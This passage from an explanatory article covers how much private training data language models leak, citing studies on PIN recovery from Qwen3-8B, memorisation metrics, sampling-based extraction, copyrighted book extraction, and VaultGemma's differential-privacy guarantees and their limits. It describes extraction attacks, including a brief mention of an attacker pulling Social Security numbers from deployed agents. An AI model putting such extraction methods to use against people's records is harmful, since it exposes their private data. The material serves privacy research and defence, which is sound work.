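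A single list reveals far less. In a test with five possible cases (four known PINs and a prompt without any PIN), one list identified the right case 77.2% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The same 3.9-fold increase would raise a chance of 1 in 10,000 only to about 4 in 10,000. Consistent with this, the attack recovered none of 12 PINs from one list and half of them from twenty lists.

The attack's success depends heavily on the model. In smaller tests with all 10,000 candidates, it recovered one of six PINs from Phi-3.5-Mini and none of six from OLMo-2-7B. Scoring Qwen's lists with either of those models worked much worse than scoring them with Qwen. Keeping a model's weights secret may not be enough to prevent leakage, however. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that an attacker trained by trial and error extracted full Social Security numbers from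 agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose weights are not public.

The figure of 12.2 bits does not measure what Qwen3-8B reveals about its training data. Bhardwaj and colleagues could estimate the leakage because one trained model supplies every row of the channel. For each row, the attacker changes the PIN in the prompt and runs the model again. If the PIN were in the training data instead, each candidate PIN would need its own training runs.

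### Text that anyone could guess

With ordinary text, a model may produce a training passage because the passage is predictable. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, give the example of "The murder was committed by", which a model might continue with "John Doe" whether or not it had seen that sentence. Their test divides the probability of a continuation after its original opening by its average probability after random openings from the training data. This stricter test excluded between 55% and 90% of the sequences that the usual test counts as memorised by the largest Llama and OPT models they studied.

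The ratio compares one model's behaviour after two kinds of opening, whereas leakage compares an attacker who has the model with one who does not. A model that has learned to count will continue "1, 2, 3, 4" with "5, 6, 7, 8" far more often than it writes those numbers elsewhere, so the ratio is high even if the model has memorised nothing.

*Counterfactual memorisation* is closer to leakage. It compares how well models predict a passage with and without that passage in their training data. These two cases are the two rows of the membership channel. To measure it for 50 passages, Tiwari and colleagues had to train a separate small model for each, leaving that passage out. The two scores had a correlation of 0.71, so the test that needs less compute is a reasonable filter but can't reliably replace counterfactual memorisation for any single passage.

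Passages written after training ended provide another baseline. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, whose developers published the data, and 5,000 similar passages from after the cutoff. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and checked whether it produced the next 10 or 50 exactly:

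| Length of continuation | Training passages reproduced | False-positive rate set by later passages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 4.1 |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 18.5 |

About a quarter of the apparent ten-token extractions would therefore be expected even if the model had never seen the text. If the rate for later passages approximates the attacker's chance of guessing correctly without the record, the leakage is about 2 bits for ten tokens and 4.2 bits for fifty. The fifty-token figure is probably too low, because the only "later" passage that the model reproduced at that length turned out to be in the training data too. Both figures assume that the attacker guesses the model's most likely continuation, and both are averages over thousands of passages, most of which the model never reproduces.

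The averages hide large differences between texts. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) calculated the probabilities that 14 models assigned to 50-token passages throughout 200 books. They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%. A passage whose tokens each had a probability of 90% would count, since its probability would be 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and the researchers got it to produce an almost perfect copy by supplying the first few words.

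### From one sample to many

If a model produces a passage with probability p in each sample, all n independent samples miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that it appears at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) bases a measure of memorisation on this formula. The usual test has the model take the most likely token at every step and checks the single result. That test misses one passage in Pythia 12B's training data because a token in the middle is only the second most likely, yet ordinary sampling produces the whole passage 16.2% of the time. *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Tiwari and Suh, 2024) found that the usual extraction rate understated leakage by a factor of up to 2.14.

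The formula gives very different workloads for the texts discussed so far:

| Text | Probability per sample | Average wait | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passage from Pythia's training data | 16.2% | 6 | 17 |
| A book passage at the 0.1% threshold | 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 |
| The planted number 281265017 | 0.004% | 25,000 | 76,000 |
| A passage with probability 10^−21 | 10^−21 | 10^21 | 3 × 10^21 |

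The last row comes from the 2026 work on matched comparisons, which set each book's threshold at the probability of the most probable 50-token passage in a later book by the same author, after removing quotations from older works. For Llama 3.1 70B the thresholds lay between 10^−27 and 10^−21. By this standard the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 samples. At a thousand samples per second, a passage with probability 10^−21 would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Such a passage may still leak to someone who can read the model's probabilities directly.

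Counting only exact matches misses text that a reader would recognise as a copy. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) give the example of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* that Llama 1 13B reproduces exactly with probability 0.143. Including two slightly altered versions raises the total probability to at least 0.358. For OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, allowing small differences raised the share of extractable sequences from 1.42% to 2.57%. In the terms of the first section, allowing these differences changes the gain function. It also raises the attacker's chance of success without the model, so the leakage does not necessarily increase.

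### Which output is genuine

When a secret appears somewhere among n samples from a model, the attacker still has to work out which sample contains it. Hayes and colleagues describe the n outputs as an *anonymity set*, a group of candidates that conceals the true record. Suppose that a model, asked for someone's phone number, gives the right one in 2% of samples. After 100 samples, the right number has appeared at least once with probability 87% and at least twice with probability 60%. If the wrong numbers never repeat, any number that appears twice must be right. But if the model also gives one particular wrong number 5% of the time, that number will usually be the most frequent, so an attacker who picks the most frequent number will usually be wrong, and taking more samples makes this mistake more likely.

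An attacker who can check guesses elsewhere doesn't have this problem. Hayes and colleagues point out that credit card and phone numbers can often be verified, so for these the whole list is useful. The gain function should then be 1 if the secret is anywhere in the list, and the baseline should be an equally long list of guesses made without the model. One sample from the model matches the planted number about once in 25,000 tries, compared with once in a billion for a blind guess. If every planted number behaved this way, the leakage to an attacker with one guess would be 15.3 bits. A list of 76,000 samples contains the number with probability 95%, compared with 0.0076% for 76,000 different blind guesses. The leakage would then be lower, at 13.6 bits, although the attacker is far more likely to succeed.

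Sampling is post-processing of the weights, so no number of samples can reveal more than the weights do. In this example the samples reveal much less, because someone who can read the model's probabilities immediately sees that the planted number ranks first. If that happened for every planted number, the leakage would be 29.9 bits. A sampling test that finds nothing therefore gives little reassurance about a model whose weights are public.

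### What nobody has calculated

No published work appears to calculate the min-entropy leakage of a full-scale language model's training data. The nearest match, *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025), measures mutual information instead, for hidden instructions and for attempts to get around a model's safeguards. It predicts that the number of queries an attack needs is inversely proportional to the number of bits each query leaks.

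Min-entropy leakage is hard to compute for a full training set because nobody has a credible prior for the contents of a web-scale text collection, and each row of the channel would require training the model many times. A developer could still estimate the leakage about planted secrets from a single training run. If 10 of 1,000 planted random nine-digit numbers ranked first among all possible nine-digit numbers, q would be about 1% and the leakage about 23.3 bits per number. This estimate would apply to secrets of that format, repeated that often, but not to a patient's medical history.

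Counting the possible outputs gives an upper limit on leakage, but it is too high to be useful. For fifty tokens from a vocabulary of 256,000, the limit is 898 bits. A useful limit has to come from how the developer trained the model.

### A language model trained with differential privacy

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, trained from scratch with DP-SGD. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10. The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may hold several short documents or part of a long one.

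Let κ again be the attacker's best chance of guessing a secret without the record that contains it, here one sequence. With the allowance δ, the earlier limit of κe^ε on reconstruction becomes

e^ε κ + δ ≈ 7.4κ + 1.1 × 10^−10.

An attacker has a one in a billion chance of guessing a random nine-digit number. If the number occurs in only one training sequence, access to the model can raise that chance to at most about 7.5 in a billion. The protection is much weaker for a yes-or-no secret. If an attacker starts with even odds on whether a sequence was in the training data, this pair of values does not rule out the attacker being right up to 88% of the time.

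When a secret is much harder to guess, δ sets the limit on the attacker's chance of guessing it. If κ is 10^−27, the guarantee allows a leakage of 57 bits, but the attacker's chance stays near one in ten billion. This δ is less strict than it looks. The 13 trillion tokens in the collection make about 12.7 billion sequences, so δ is close to one divided by the number of sequences, and it is usually set well below that.

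Training with differential privacy made the model considerably worse. VaultGemma answered 11.2% of the questions in TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while Google's ordinary model of the same size, Gemma 3 1B, answered 39.8%. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a description, the scores were 39.1% and 61.0%. Google says VaultGemma is about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Some of the difference in scores may be due to other improvements in Gemma 3, since VaultGemma follows Gemma 2's older recipe.

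To test for memorisation, Google's researchers took about a million random passages from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each and compared its next 50 with the original text. VaultGemma reproduced none of the passages, even allowing for differences of up to 10%. Every ordinary Gemma model reproduced some on the same kind of test, so the test could detect memorisation. But most passages in a random sample occur only once or a few times in the training data, and the guarantee protects those best.

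### One fact in many sequences

In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi chose passages that were likely to be memorised. Each passage occurs at least five times in the Pile, a large public text collection, and its opening has only one continuation there. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6% of about 14,500 such passages exactly, and 9.8% when given five tries. Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary model trained on a similar recipe, reproduced 10.9%, and 13.6% with five tries.

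The comparison is imperfect because Gemma 2 2B is twice as large as VaultGemma, and larger models tend to memorise more, so noise may account for only part of the difference. The study also had no matched passages from outside the training data, so some of the 7.6% may be predictable text. Predictability does not explain one example, in which VaultGemma was given the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a random-looking string of 40 characters, and produced the second half. The second half holds 80 bits, and the leakage is close to 80 bits for someone who does not know what the hash was computed from.

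None of this violates the guarantee. VaultGemma's developers sampled some documents into the training data up to seven times, and the guarantee counts each copy as a separate unit. By group privacy, a secret that occurs in k sequences has a guarantee of kε, and δ grows as well. For a random nine-digit number, the standard conversion gives these limits:

| Sequences that contain the number | Largest chance of a right first guess |
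|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 130 million |
| 5 | 1 in 45,000 |
| 7 | 1 in 820 |
| 10 | 49% |
| 11 or more | No limit |

A calculation based on the actual noise could give lower limits, but the pattern would be the same. Removing exact copies does not solve the problem, because the same fact can appear in different words or in different documents. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) studied 13 secrets in the emails of the energy company Enron. Even after the researchers removed duplicate samples, each secret still occurred in more than one sample, and the most common secret occurred in about 3% of the samples.

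Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that if a fact occurs in a single sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but that it can generally supply a fact that many sequences contain. The first claim is too strong for a guarantee of ε = 2, which allows the odds on a yes-or-no fact to shift by a factor of up to 7.4. A useful language model does have to learn facts that many documents contain, such as that Paris is in France, but DP-SGD cannot distinguish that fact from a home address that a harasser has posted on fifty websites.

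Sinha and McKenna recommend protecting all of a user's data as one unit when the developer can tell which data belongs to which user. This is often hard to tell. An email, for example, has one sender but often several recipients, and it may quote somebody else, so the Enron study protected only single samples.

Since VaultGemma, no larger language model appears to have been trained with differential privacy from the start. In the June 2026 talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) still presented VaultGemma as the proof that the method works at production scale, then discussed companies that fine-tune existing models on their own records. Private fine-tuning protects only those records. Any original training text the model had already memorised stays in the weights, and an attacker can still extract it.
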